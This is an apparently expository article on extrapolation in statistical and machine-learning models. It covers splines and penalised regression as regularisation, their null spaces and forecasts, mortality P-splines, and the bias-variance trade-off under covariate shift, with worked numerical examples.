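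The model class has to be able to combine the features correctly. For the target $\sin x \cos 2x$, linear regression on $\sin x$, $\cos x$, $\sin 2x$ and $\cos 2x$ had an error of about 82% outside the window, because no weighted sum of those four terms equals $\sin x \cos 2x$. A neural network, which can multiply features together, had an error of 2.5%. But the flexible network was the model that failed on the power law, so neither type of model is safer in general.

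Even with perfect features, the model also needs enough data. For targets in which all the angles interact, it needed roughly $4^d$ points or more for $d$ angles, which is 256 for four angles and 65,536 for eight. With four angles, it did worse than predicting the average when given 81 points and explained 99% of the variation when given 625. When data were short, it did equally badly inside the window, so an analyst would have had some warning.

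When the features were only slightly wrong, nobody could have detected this from the training range. With two angles, features whose frequency was off by 10% gave an error of 0.004 inside the window, slightly lower than the exact features did. Outside the window, their typical error was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the exact features and 0.554 with no such features, so approximate knowledge was still much better than none here.

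In a problem with four interacting angles, a network given only some of the correct features extrapolated worse than one given none. The error was 0.35 with no correct features, 0.50 to 0.60 with the features for one, two or three angles, and 0.009 with the features for all four.

A model class can be wrong even when the data determine a single best model within it. *From inverse problems to neural operators* gives the example of a straight line fitted to data from a quadratic function. Least squares gives a unique line, but that line diverges from the curve as soon as it leaves the range of the data.

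## In what sense is a parametric model a form of regularisation?

The straight line fitted by ordinary linear regression is the limit of a family of penalised fits as the penalty strength $\lambda$ grows without bound, even though the regression itself has no $\lambda$ to set and no extra term in its loss. The same is true of a large class of parametric models, and the limiting model also determines how the more flexible fits in the family behave outside their data.

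### The smoothing spline and its two limits

A smoothing spline is the curve $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \int f''(x)^2\,dx$$

over all functions smooth enough for the integral to exist. The second derivative $f''$ measures how sharply the curve bends, so the penalty is the total squared bending. In his lecture slides, Wood, in *Smoothing and basis expansions*, compares the curve to a flexible wooden strip attached to the data points by vertical springs. The strip settles where its bending energy plus the energy in the springs is smallest, and $\lambda$ corresponds to its stiffness.

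The smoothing spline is a standard example of a nonparametric method, since the analyst does not choose a family of curves in advance. The fitted curve always consists of cubic pieces that join smoothly at the data points, as Shalizi's lecture chapter *Splines* explains, and with enough pieces such curves can approximate any well-behaved function.

As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the spline turns into the ordinary linear regression fit. The spline minimises the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda$ times the bending. The least-squares line has no bending, so its total is just its sum of squared errors, $E$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The spline's total is therefore at most $E$, so its bending is at most $E/\lambda$, which goes to zero as $\lambda$ grows. Only straight lines have no bending, and the least-squares line has the smallest squared error among them, so it is the limit.

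At the other end, $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero. If no two data points share the same $x$, some smooth curve with total squared bending $K$ passes through all of them. Its penalised error is $\lambda K$. The spline minimises penalised error, so its squared error is at most $\lambda K$, which also goes to zero. In the limit, the spline is the curve with the least total squared bending among all those that interpolate the data.

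Shalizi's example fits a curve that predicts each day's return on the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's, using 2,527 pairs of returns. The penalty strength chosen by cross-validation gave the curve the equivalent of 4.2 free constants, compared with two for a straight line. Stronger penalties moved the curve toward the regression line.

That figure of 4.2 is the curve's effective degrees of freedom. To see where it comes from, write the curve as a weighted sum of $p$ fixed functions. With a suitable choice of these functions, the penalty multiplies each weight in the unpenalised fit by a factor

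$$\frac{1}{1 + \lambda s_i}.$$

Here $s_i$ is large if function $i$ bends a lot or the data only weakly constrain its weight, and it is zero if the function does not bend. The effective degrees of freedom are the sum of these factors. With no penalty, every factor is 1 and the sum is $p$. As $\lambda$ grows, the factors of all the bending functions fall toward zero, leaving only the functions with $s_i = 0$, which the penalty never shrinks.

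The null space of a penalty is the set of functions for which the penalty is zero. For squared bending, these are the straight lines $a + bx$. A line has two free constants, so the effective degrees of freedom fall towards two as the penalty is strengthened.

### Penalties built around other families

Straight lines are special here only because the penalty uses the second derivative. Heckman and Ramsay (2000), in *Penalized regression with model-based penalties*, observe that supposedly model-free methods such as spline smoothing "depend implicitly on a parametric model", which in this case is the straight line. They propose choosing that model deliberately. In place of $f''$, they penalise

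$$Lf = f^{(m)} + w_{m-1}(x)\,f^{(m-1)} + \dots + w_1(x)\,f' + w_0(x)\,f,$$

where $f^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th derivative and the analyst picks the weights $w_j(x)$. $L$ is called a linear differential operator, and the penalty is $\lambda\int (Lf)^2$. Its null space consists of the functions with $Lf = 0$, which form a parametric family with $m$ free constants. The argument about straight lines carries over unchanged, so an infinite penalty gives the least-squares fit within that family.

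| $Lf$ | Functions with zero penalty | What the family describes |
|---|---|---|
| $f''$ | $a + bx$ | A steady trend |
| $f'' + \omega^2 f$ | $a\cos\omega x + b\sin\omega x$ | Harmonic motion of known frequency |
| $f'' + \gamma f'$ | $a + b e^{-\gamma x}$ | Approach to a plateau, or exponential growth if $\gamma$ is negative |
| $f'''' + \omega^2 f''$ | $a + bx + c\cos\omega x + d\sin\omega x$ | A trend with a cycle on top |

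*The theory and application of penalized methods* (Heckman, 2011) shows how to work backwards from a family to its operator. For the family of all multiples of one function $u$, the operator is $Lf = f' - (u'/u)f$, which is zero for every member of the family. For example, multiples of $x^2$ give $Lf = f' - 2f/x$. For a family built from $m$ functions, finding the operator's weights requires solving $m$ linear equations at each $x$. These equations sometimes have no solution. In one of Heckman's examples, a constant plus the damped wave $e^{-x}\sin x$, they have none wherever $\sin x = \cos x$, so the range of $x$ has to avoid those points.

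The last operator in the table comes from a study Heckman recounts, in which she and Ramsay analysed the incidence of melanoma among men in Connecticut from 1936 to 1972. Incidence rose over time with a roughly periodic variation. An ordinary smoothing spline followed the data fairly well but slightly flattened the cycle, because it penalises the bending that every peak and trough requires. The operator with $\omega = 0.58$, a period of about 10.8 years, penalises neither a linear trend nor a cycle of that length, and using it removed the flattening. The form of the penalty came from an established parametric model of melanoma, so the existence of a cycle was prior knowledge, but the cycle's length, set by $\omega$, came from fitting that model to the same data.

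Heckman and Ramsay report that their estimates perform well, particularly when $L\mu$ is small, where $\mu$ is the true function. A short argument explains why. The fitted values are weighted sums of the measurements, so the average fit over repeated samples, $\bar f$, is the curve the method would produce from data without noise. On such data, the true function itself has no error and costs $\lambda\int(L\mu)^2$. The fit $\bar f$ cannot cost more, so

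$$\sum_i \big(\mu(x_i) - \bar f(x_i)\big)^2 \le \lambda \int (L\mu)^2\,dx.$$

The left-hand side is the squared bias, summed over the data points. The bias is zero at any penalty strength if the true function belongs to the chosen family, and small if the function is close to the family. An analyst with a good approximate model can therefore smooth heavily without adding much bias. However, the bound covers only the data points.

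The construction only works for families that form a linear space, because the functions with $Lf = 0$ always do, meaning that the sum of any two of them is also in the family. Power laws $ax^b$ with both constants unknown do not qualify, because $x^2 + x^3$ is not a power law. An analyst can get around this by fixing $b$ in advance, by estimating it first (as with $\omega$ in the melanoma study), or by taking logarithms of both variables, which turns power laws into straight lines. Penalising the distance from $f$ to the nearest member of the family also works, and does so for almost any parametric model, but it lacks the neat theory of linear operators.

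### Past the last measurement

Suppose the data end at $x = b$, but the penalty is integrated up to a later point $T$, where we need a prediction. There are no measurements between $b$ and $T$, so the curve beyond $b$ does not affect the squared error and can only add to the penalty. Exactly one continuation satisfies $Lf = 0$ and matches the fitted curve's value and first $m-1$ derivatives at $b$. It is the minimiser, because it adds nothing to the penalty and every other continuation adds something.

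This holds for any positive $\lambda$, however small, so a spline can follow every bump in the data and still continue beyond them as a member of the parametric family. The penalty also favours $f$ over $f + r\max(0, x-b)$, although no measurement inside the range could distinguish them. Spreading a change of slope $r$ evenly over a width $h$ incurs a penalty of $\lambda r^2/h$, which grows without bound as $h$ shrinks to zero and the bend becomes a kink.

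An ordinary cubic smoothing spline continues as a straight line beyond the data. If it is fitted with a weak penalty to dense and very precise measurements of $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the curve reaches $x = \pi$ at height 0 with a slope of $-1$ and keeps that slope from there on. At $3\pi$ it predicts about $-6.3$, where the true value is 0.

With the harmonic operator $f'' + f$, the continuation from the same height and slope is $-\sin(x - \pi) = \sin x$, so the prediction is correct at any distance. If the analyst's frequency is 10% too high, the continuation is $-\sin(1.1(x-\pi))/1.1$, which is off by about 0.5 at $x = 3\pi$. If the data had come from the degree-nine Taylor polynomial, the harmonic penalty would still have produced a sinusoid, with an error of nearly 800 at $x = 3\pi$.

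The power law $x^2$ and the exponential $4^{x-1}$ show the dependence on $L$ even more clearly. Both equal 4 at $x = 2$, where the training data end. If $L$ involves only $f$ and $f'$, the continuation depends only on the curve's height at that point, so a close fit to either curve leads to the same predictions beyond it.

| $Lf$ | Functions with zero penalty | Prediction at $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
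| $f'$ | Constants | 4 |
| $f' - 2f/x$ | Multiples of $x^2$ | 100 |
| $f' - (\ln 4)f$ | Multiples of $4^x$ | 262,144 |

The fits here are flexible enough to follow any smooth curve between 1 and 2, but the choice of operator still decides the prediction. This suggests that rigidity is not why the choice of scale mattered so much in Aguilar and colleagues' experiments with these two curves, where the fits were straight lines on a logarithmic scale.

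Statisticians often use a simpler version of the same idea, the P-spline, which builds the curve from many small bell-shaped pieces called B-splines. The penalty acts on the heights $a_j$ of neighbouring pieces, for instance through the second differences $a_j - 2a_{j-1} + a_{j-2}$. Beyond the data, these heights appear only in the penalty, and setting each $a_j$ to $2a_{j-1} - a_{j-2}$ makes every further term zero, so the heights continue in a straight line. Eilers and Marx (2010), in *Splines, Knots, and Penalties*, prove more generally that with a penalty on differences of order $d$, the curve extrapolates as a polynomial of degree $d-1$.

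In a gap in the middle of the data, by contrast, the curve has to fit measurements on both sides, which usually incurs a penalty. Eilers and Marx show that the curve fills such a gap with a polynomial of degree $2d-1$. With $d = 2$, the curve is cubic across gaps and straight beyond the ends.

Replacing the second difference with $a_j - 2\varphi a_{j-1} + a_{j-2}$, where $\varphi = \cos(2\pi/p)$, makes the limit a sine wave with a period of $p$ steps. The data determine the wave's height and phase. *Twenty years of P-splines* (Eilers, Marx and Durbán, 2015), co-written by the inventors of P-splines, describes this penalty as usually more attractive than the standard one for smoothing and interpolating seasonal data with a known period.

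Insurers have used P-splines to forecast death rates, sometimes up to fifty years ahead. Currie, Durban and Eilers (2004), in *Smoothing and forecasting mortality rates*, fitted them to British insurance records of deaths among male policyholders from 1947 to 1999. They treat future years as missing data, so a single calculation both smooths the data and produces the forecast. They note that the order of the penalty often makes little difference to the smoothed curve within the data but is critical for a forecast, because it determines the forecast's form. A first-order penalty keeps the forecast at the last fitted rate, a second-order penalty extends the latest trend in the log rate as a straight line, and a third-order penalty extends it as a parabola.

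### When a preference becomes a constraint

Shalizi points out that each penalty strength corresponds to a cap on how much the curve may bend. Let $f_\lambda$ be the penalised fit and $C$ its total squared bending. If another curve had bending of at most $C$ and fitted the data better, it would have a lower penalised objective than $f_\lambda$, which is impossible because $f_\lambda$ minimises that objective. So $f_\lambda$ is also the best fit among all curves with bending of at most $C$. A stronger penalty means a lower cap, and a cap of zero allows only straight lines, so choosing a linear model is the same as setting the cap to zero.

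The Bayesian reading gives the same result. Wood writes the prior that corresponds to the spline penalty as proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\int f''(x)^2\,dx\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This prior is unusual because it is completely flat over the null space. It treats all straight lines as equally plausible, whatever their slope or height, and expresses a belief only about departures from straightness. Heckman describes an equivalent construction, due to Kimeldorf and Wahba for derivative penalties and to Kohn and Ansley for general $L$. In this construction, $Lf$ is random noise of variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$ at each point. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the noise vanishes and all the prior probability falls on functions with $Lf = 0$.

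A hard constraint is therefore a prior that gives zero probability to every function outside the permitted set. Zero times any likelihood is zero, so no amount of evidence can make an excluded function possible. A soft preference keeps every smooth function possible. If an analyst doubles the number of measurements at the same inputs, every $s_i$ in the shrinkage factors halves, which has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. With enough data, the factors approach 1 and the spline follows the true curve, even if that curve is far from linear. This is a good reason to prefer soft penalties to restrictions, as Wilson does.

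That advantage applies only where there are data. Beyond the last measurement, the fitted curve belongs to the null space for every positive $\lambda$, so adding data within the range cannot remove the preference there. The data affect only which member of the family the curve follows.

Suppose we have dense, noise-free measurements of $x^2$ between 1 and 2. The least-squares line through them has a slope of 3 and predicts 27.8 at $x = 10$, where the true value is 100. A weakly penalised smoothing spline fits the curve almost perfectly between 1 and 2, but beyond the data it continues along the tangent at $x = 2$, with a slope of 4, and predicts 36 at $x = 10$. That is only about eight units closer to the true value than the line's prediction.

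Taylor's theorem gives the exact error for any fit that continues as a straight line. Writing $e = \mu - f$ for the difference between the truth and the fit,

$$e(T) = e(b) + (T - b)\,e'(b) + \int_b^T (T - u)\,\mu''(u)\,du.$$

The first two terms are errors in height and slope at the edge of the data, which more measurements can reduce. The integral is the bending of the true function beyond the edge. In the example it equals 64, the spline's entire error, and no measurement between 1 and 2 can change it. Other operators have a similar formula, with $L\mu$ in place of $\mu''$. An analyst therefore needs a reason to believe that $L\mu$ stays small beyond the data in order to trust an extrapolation from a penalised fit.

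The soft version does have one clear advantage outside the data, which is that it gives a more honest account of its uncertainty. In the Bayesian model behind the cubic spline, the variance of the true function around the prediction includes the term

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{(T-b)^3}{3},$$

in addition to the uncertainty about the height and slope at the edge. Doubling the distance from the data multiplies this term by eight. In linear regression $\lambda$ is infinite and the term disappears, because the model allows no possibility that the trend will bend. The straight-line forecast could be the same in both cases, but only the spline's interval allows for the chance that the line is the wrong shape. Even that allowance assumes that the function will bend about as much beyond the data as the prior expects.

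### Unstable polynomials and misleading parameter counts

High-degree polynomials are an obvious objection to treating parametric models as strongly regularised. A polynomial of degree nine is a parametric model with ten constants, yet a small change in the data can change its predictions enormously a short distance outside the range of the data. If a parametric form is an infinitely strong penalty, this instability is hard to explain.

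A penalty can be infinitely strong and still have a large null space, the set of functions it does not penalise. Degree-nine polynomials are the limit of an infinite penalty on the tenth derivative, so fitting one is still a form of regularisation in the mathematical sense. But this penalty leaves ten constants free, and some of them multiply terms that grow very fast outside the data. Eilers and Marx give a milder warning about fourth-order penalties, which extrapolate as cubics and may be more flexible than the problem requires. A parametric model can therefore still give unstable forecasts, depending on which functions the penalty leaves free, how fast they grow and how well the data determine their constants.

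The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how rigid a model is. Eilers and colleagues fitted a curve made of 43 B-splines to ten data points without difficulty, because the penalty makes up for the missing information. They recommend 100 B-splines as a routine choice. Currie and colleagues' curve for deaths at age 65 had 23 coefficients, but the chosen penalty reduced its effective degrees of freedom to about six.

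A model with few parameters can also be very flexible. The function $\sin(\theta x)$ has only one, but for suitably chosen inputs we can make its signs match any pattern of pluses and minuses by choosing $\theta$. This one-parameter family can fit noise as readily as a very large model. It isn't a linear space, so it is not the null space of any linear operator.

These examples count against a loose version of the thesis, in which few parameters mean a lot of useful prior knowledge. They don't count against the version based on null spaces, because it doesn't depend on the number of parameters. For linear smoothers, the effective degrees of freedom measure rigidity better than a parameter count does. But they describe only how strongly the fitted values respond to the observations within the range of the data, so two penalties with the same effective degrees of freedom can extrapolate in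 completely different ways.

### Wrong families

A second objection is that the parametric family may be misspecified. If it does not contain the true function, more data make the fit converge to the wrong answer while its estimated uncertainty shrinks, as with the straight line fitted to $x^2$. A nonparametric method would eventually recover the curve, so it seems odd to say that the line encodes more prior knowledge.

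This is a fair criticism of using a hard constraint without good evidence for it, but it is consistent with the constraint being a prior, because a prior that gives the truth zero probability should behave this way. The spline is also misspecified beyond the data, since it too continues as a line.

In *Smooth constrained mortality forecasting*, Camarda (2019) argues that the usual parametric models of mortality and their relatives are too rigid to capture some features of changing death rates. He says P-splines describe past mortality better than any competitor but forecast it unreliably, because they extend recent trends without regard to plausibility. They can predict rising mortality at particular ages, and the trends for neighbouring ages may then cross. Extending the logarithm of the death rate in a straight line is a reasonable default for a few years, but if the lines for two ages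 converge, they will eventually cross.

Camarda addresses this by adding more penalties. His model requires future death rates to stay within plausible ranges, calculated from past data, for both their pattern across ages and their rate of change over time. The extra penalties are asymmetric, meaning that they are zero while a forecast stays inside these ranges and large once it leaves. He illustrates the method on Danish women and American men, using data from 1960 to 2016 to forecast to 2050. He also compares it with five other methods on eight populations by forecasting years excluded from the data used to fit the models. He reports that it outperformed both plain P-splines and the methods in common use.

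The comparison suggests that the plain P-spline's weakness came from what its penalty failed to constrain, not from its flexibility. Adding the knowledge that mortality has a characteristic age profile and changes gradually restricts the forecast without fixing a formula for it. But the permitted ranges come from the past, so a new disease or a medical breakthrough could still take death rates outside them.

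### Priors in nonparametric methods

Nonparametric models can also contain prior knowledge, as Heckman and Ramsay's observation about splines shows. In time series, *Local Linear Forecasts Using Cubic Smoothing Splines* (Hyndman, King and colleagues, 2002) shows that its cubic smoothing spline model is a special case of ARIMA(0,2,2), a standard parametric model in which the second differences of a series are a short weighted sum of random shocks. The spline model, though called nonparametric, is therefore more restricted than the ARIMA model, and the restriction did not make its forecasts worse.

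Gaussian process regression, a common nonparametric method in machine learning, has a different default. The analyst chooses a covariance function $S(x, x')$, which describes how closely related the unknown function's values are at two inputs. Heckman shows that, with a prior mean of zero, the prediction at $x$ is a weighted sum of $S(x, x_1), \dots, S(x, x_n)$, one term for each data point. If the covariance fades with distance, as many popular ones do, every term approaches zero far from the data, and so does the prediction. The corresponding penalty penalises every function except zero, so an infinite penalty would give the zero function everywhere, just as an infinite ridge penalty sets every coefficient to zero.

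Each of these methods extrapolates in some default way, and the analyst chooses between these defaults. A practical advantage of a parametric model is that its default is obvious. Anyone who fits a line knows that the forecast will be a line, but users of a smoothing package may not realise that their forecast will be a line too. The term "nonparametric" describes how a method behaves as data accumulate inside the observed range, so the analyst cannot infer from it how the method will extrapolate.

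### Is every assumption a regulariser?

The most general objection is that this usage makes "regularisation" too broad. If penalties, model families and the choice of input features all count, the word covers every assumption an analyst makes, and "regularisation helps extrapolation" means little more than "assumptions help extrapolation". "Inductive bias" already names the whole collection. There is also a case for von Rueden and colleagues' narrower usage, since a penalty term that enforces a law of physics serves a different purpose from one that keeps a matrix invertible.

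For models that are linear in their constants, the claim that a parametric model is a form of regularisation can be stated precisely, in terms of a specific penalty, its null space and a limit. The claim has testable implications, for example that a very flexible spline will forecast in a straight line, and that changing the order of its penalty will change the form of the forecast while barely affecting the fit. It also suggests that an analyst who only half believes a formula could penalise departures from it instead of imposing it. Physics-informed neural networks apply much the same idea to known differential equations.

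The claim gets weaker as the models get further from this setting. Any restriction, including a neural network's architecture, can be described as an infinite penalty on whatever it excludes, but this description predicts very little unless we can work out which functions incur no penalty. The mathematics also gives no way to tell good families from bad ones, since the operators for $x^2$ and $4^x$ are equally valid regularisers.

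## What does the bias-variance account say about extrapolation?

The usual argument for a restrictive model can hold even when the model's assumptions are false. A straight line can predict better than a flexible curve even when the true relationship is slightly curved, because the line depends less on the noise in the sample. Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. The same trade-off exists outside the range of the data, but bias and variance can be thousands of times larger there, so the model that balances them best inside the range may be the wrong choice outside it.

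### Splitting the error at a single input

Suppose that outputs follow $y = g(x) + \varepsilon$, where $g$ is the true function and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A fitting method turns a training set $D$ into a prediction $f(x; D)$. A different training set would give a different prediction, so let $\bar f(x)$ be the average over all the training sets that could have arisen. The error on a new case at $x$ then has three parts:

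$$y - f(x;D) = \varepsilon + \big[g(x) - \bar f(x)\big] + \big[\bar f(x) - f(x;D)\big].$$

Now square both sides and average over the noise and the training sets. The middle part is a fixed number. The other two average to zero, and they are independent because the noise in a new case has nothing to do with the training set. All the cross-products therefore vanish, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(x;D))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \big(g(x) - \bar f(x)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x;D) - \bar f(x))^2\big].$$

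The three terms are the noise, the squared bias and the variance.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, measured the last two terms experimentally. In one task, a method had to learn from 100 examples whether points in a rectangle lay above or below a sine curve. They repeated the training on 100 independent samples, which let them estimate $\bar f$ directly. For a method that predicted by averaging the $k$ nearest training cases, the variance fell and the bias rose as $k$ grew. The best $k$ was two or three with exact labels, but eight or nine when they added randomness to the labels near the curve. Among the neural networks they tried, one with 15 hidden units (the adjustable elements between input and output) did best on the exact task, and one with a single hidden unit did best on the noisy task.

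This is the usual complexity curve. Very simple models have a large bias, very flexible ones have a large variance, and the total error is lowest somewhere in between. More noise moves the best point toward simpler models. (Very large networks can depart from this curve, in a pattern called double descent.)

Nothing in the derivation requires $x$ to be near the training data. For a test population whose inputs have density $q(x)$, the average error is

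$$\sigma^2 + \int \big[\text{bias}^2(x) + \text{variance}(x)\big]\,q(x)\,dx.$$

Under covariate shift $g$ stays the same, so moving to a new population changes only the weights $q(x)$, not the bias and variance at each input. Inputs that had little weight may now have a lot. If $g$ itself changes, there is a further error, because the method was learning the old $g$.

A model's complexity also depends on the inputs it is used on. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) therefore extends degrees of freedom, a measure of complexity, from the training inputs to new ones, and splits the extended measure into parts due to bias, variance and covariate shift.

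### Eleven points and three polynomials

Suppose an analyst has one measurement at each of 11 equally spaced points between −1 and 1, and fits a line, a quadratic and a cubic by least squares. The variances are easiest to find if we build the polynomials from four functions:

$$p_0 = 1,\qquad p_1 = x,\qquad p_2 = x^2 - 0.4,\qquad p_3 = x^3 - 0.712x.$$

With these constants, the product of any two of the functions sums to zero over the 11 points, so least squares estimates the weight on each one separately. The estimated weight on $p_k$ has variance $\sigma^2/N_k$, where $N_k$ is the sum of $p_k(x_i)^2$ over the training inputs. These sums are 11, 4.4, 1.373 and 0.395. A polynomial of degree $d$ therefore has prediction variance

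$$\sigma^2 \sum_{k=0}^{d} \frac{p_k(x)^2}{N_k}.$$

The table gives this variance in multiples of $\sigma^2$.

| Input | Line | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| $x = 1$ | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| $x = 2$ | 1.0 | 10.4 | 120 |
| $x = 3$ | 2.1 | 56 | 1,620 |

Averaged over the training inputs, the variance is the number of free constants divided by 11, so the cubic has twice the variance of the line. At $x = 3$, the cubic's variance is about 760 times the line's.

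This is a good reason to be wary of flexible polynomials outside the data, but it concerns only the variance. Now suppose the truth is a straight line plus $c\,p_3(x)$, with $c = 2\sigma$. The extra term never exceeds $0.58\sigma$ between −1 and 1, so it is easy to miss among the noise, but it is about $50\sigma$ at $x = 3$. Because $p_3$ is orthogonal to $p_0$ and $p_1$ over the training points, the average fitted line equals the straight part of the truth, and its bias is the missing term. The errors below are again in multiples of $\sigma^2$ and leave out the noise in the new case.

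| Model | Squared bias, training inputs | Variance, training inputs | Total | Squared bias at $x = 3$ | Variance at $x = 3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 2,473 | 2.1 | 2,475 |
| Quadratic | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 2,473 | 56 | 2,529 |
| Cubic | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 1,620 | 1,620 |

The line has the lowest average error inside the training range, but the cubic has the lowest error at $x = 3$. The difference at $x = 3$ is so large that, if the other test cases are spread evenly over the training inputs, the cubic has the lower average error once more than about one case in 22,500 lies there.

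The rankings reverse only when the size of $c$ is between about $1.6\sigma$ and $2.25\sigma$. Below that range the line is better in both places, and above it the cubic is. The analyst cannot easily tell which case applies, because the standard error of the estimated $c$ is $1.6\sigma$. Even a true value of $2\sigma$ is hard to distinguish from zero, much like the matched curves in Aguilar and colleagues' experiments.

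Neither model predicts well at $x = 3$, where the typical error is about $40\sigma$ for the cubic and $50\sigma$ for the line. Choosing the right complexity helps a little here, but a good prediction would need information about the cubic term that these 11 measurements don't contain.

### Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat on designed bias

Geman and colleagues thought the most interesting learning problems were problems of extrapolation. They were responding to a hope, common at the time, that neural networks would learn to see and hear from raw examples, without built-in knowledge of images or speech. Theory seemed to support this hope because many nonparametric methods are consistent, meaning their predictions converge to the true function as the training set grows without limit. A neural network can be consistent too, if its size grows slowly enough with the data for both bias and variance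 to go to zero.

They replied that no real training set comes close to that limit. They imagined a machine that had to recognise every legible handwritten character, whatever the pen, size, angle, lighting or background. People can label these characters without ambiguity, so a perfect classifier exists, and a consistent method would find it given enough data. But for a task this complex, they wrote, a large enough training set "exists only in theory".

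Since the training examples never cover all possible inputs, the machine has to extrapolate using a rule implied by its design. "Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" says we can usually expect this rule to be continuity (similar inputs get similar outputs) or parsimony, but argues that neither is enough in most interesting cases. The sine-curve task illustrates why. Suppose we use the nearest-neighbour method to classify points far to the left or right of the rectangle. With few data and a small $k$, the boundary it draws there depends heavily on which training points fall near the ends. With more data and a larger $k$, the variance disappears and the boundary settles near the horizontal axis, but this is still wrong because the true boundary is a sine curve.

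The same thing can happen inside the rectangle. If the sine curve gains periods while the sample size stays fixed, there are soon too few examples to trace each wave, and in their terms interpolation has turned into extrapolation. As a remedy, they mention favouring periodic solutions in advance, for instance with a Fourier series, which is close to what Aguilar and colleagues did with sine and cosine features.

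Consistency is no help with extrapolation in the strict sense either, because the usual definitions cover only inputs drawn from the training distribution.

Geman and colleagues concluded that the way out of the bias-variance dilemma is to give up generality and introduce bias on purpose. The bias has to be harmless for the problem, so the restricted set of functions must still contain the true function or a good approximation to it. The restriction then reduces variance and adds little error. The same restriction would increase error on other problems, so someone has to design a suitable bias for each one. Geman and colleagues thought that in many cases this would amount to solving the problem. For example, a machine with a built-in representation of objects that ignores their orientation would only have to store a label for each object, though it could never distinguish an upright object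 from an upside-down one.

They thought nonparametric methods were useful for some problems. General Motors had used one to study a metal-casting process with 80 variables and only 470 examples, and cut the scrap rate by more than 75%. The engineers did not need to extrapolate, because they only had to find some reliable settings, not predict the outcome for every possible setting. In lending, a bank might have thousands of past loans described by about 20 variables, which is enough data to do without a strong model.

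### The handwritten numerals

Their main experiment on designed bias used 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, stored as black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained on samples of 200 digits and tested on 600 others. The nearest-neighbour method needs a measure of how far apart two images are, and the standard choice was the Hamming distance, the number of pixels that differ. By this measure, a digit can be far from a copy of itself shifted two pixels to the left.

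The alternative distance measured how much one image had to deform to match the other. Shifting a digit added nothing to this distance, and slightly changing the angle of a stroke added little. This built in the knowledge that such changes rarely turn one digit into another. The best nearest-neighbour result with the pixel-based distance was almost the same as the best neural network result. Using the deformation-based distance instead brought the nearest-neighbour error significantly below both.

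The two nearest-neighbour experiments used the same learning rule and data, so the gain must come from the distance measure. This supports the claim that a well-chosen bias can help more than a change of general-purpose method. It is weaker evidence about extrapolation in the usual sense, because the test digits came from the same collection as the training digits. The researcher who collected them had also asked the writers to copy a standard model for each digit. Nobody tested the method on new writers or a different style of handwriting.

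### Forecasts that failed and forecasts that lasted

Later results overturned Geman and colleagues' prediction that learning to recognise objects in real scenes from examples would be "for all practical matters, not feasible" because it would take too many of them. In 2012 a neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs won the ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin, and networks now recognise objects, speech and handwriting well from nearly raw data. On images and speech, networks that learn their own internal features have also done far better than other nonlinear devices, such as Gaussian kernels, though Geman and colleagues saw no reason to expect a network's adjustable hidden units to do much better.

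The 2012 network was convolutional, so it had a designed bias, and its success partly supports the advice of Geman and colleagues. But from 2020 onward, transformers with much less built-in knowledge of images matched convolutional networks after training on hundreds of millions of pictures. Geman and colleagues were right that a flexible method needs an enormous training set for such tasks, but wrong to think that nobody would ever have one.

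Their point about inputs that the data do not cover has held up better. In 2026, Aguilar and colleagues' plain network still failed just outside the section of a sine wave it was trained on. Collecting hundreds of millions of photographs covers more of the range of likely photographs, so a model needs to extrapolate less often, but extrapolation itself becomes no easier.

### What cross-validation tunes

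In a penalised model, the penalty strength $\lambda$ controls the same trade-off. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, write out the bias and variance of ridge regression along the principal directions of the training inputs, which are combinations of inputs that are uncorrelated with one another. Let $d_j$ be the sum of squares of the training inputs along direction $j$, and $\theta_j$ the true coefficient there. The squared bias and the variance of the ridge estimate of $\theta_j$ are

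$$\frac{\lambda^2\theta_j^2}{(d_j+\lambda)^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d_j}{(d_j+\lambda)^2}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ increases the first and reduces the second. To get the error in a new population, suppose the inputs there are uncorrelated along the same directions, with mean square $t_j$ along direction $j$. The error is then the sum of these two terms over all directions, each weighted by $t_j$. Setting its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives

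$$\lambda^* = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_j w_j}{\sum_j w_j\theta_j^2}, \qquad w_j = \frac{t_j d_j}{(d_j+\lambda^*)^3}.$$

The best penalty is the noise variance divided by a weighted average of the squared coefficients. If there is no shift, $t_j$ is proportional to $d_j$ and the formula reduces to the one in Timmermans and Alvarez. A shift changes the weights, so the best penalty tends to fall if the new population varies more along directions with large coefficients, and to rise if it varies more along directions with small ones.

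For example, take 100 training cases with 20 uncorrelated inputs, each with variance 1, and noise variance 10. One input has a coefficient of 2 and the other nineteen have coefficients of 0.1. In the new population, the input with coefficient 2 has five times the standard deviation, so its variance is 25.

| Test population | Best $\lambda$ | Error at $\lambda = 47.7$ | Error at $\lambda = 4.4$ |
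|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 47.7 | 1.35 | 1.84 |
| Important input five times as spread out | 4.4 | 12.5 | 4.2 |

The stronger penalty is right for the training population because it suppresses the noise in nineteen nearly useless coefficients. It also shrinks the important coefficient by about a third, and in the new population that bias adds 25 times as much to the error. If the nineteen weak inputs had spread out instead, the best penalty would have risen to 544.

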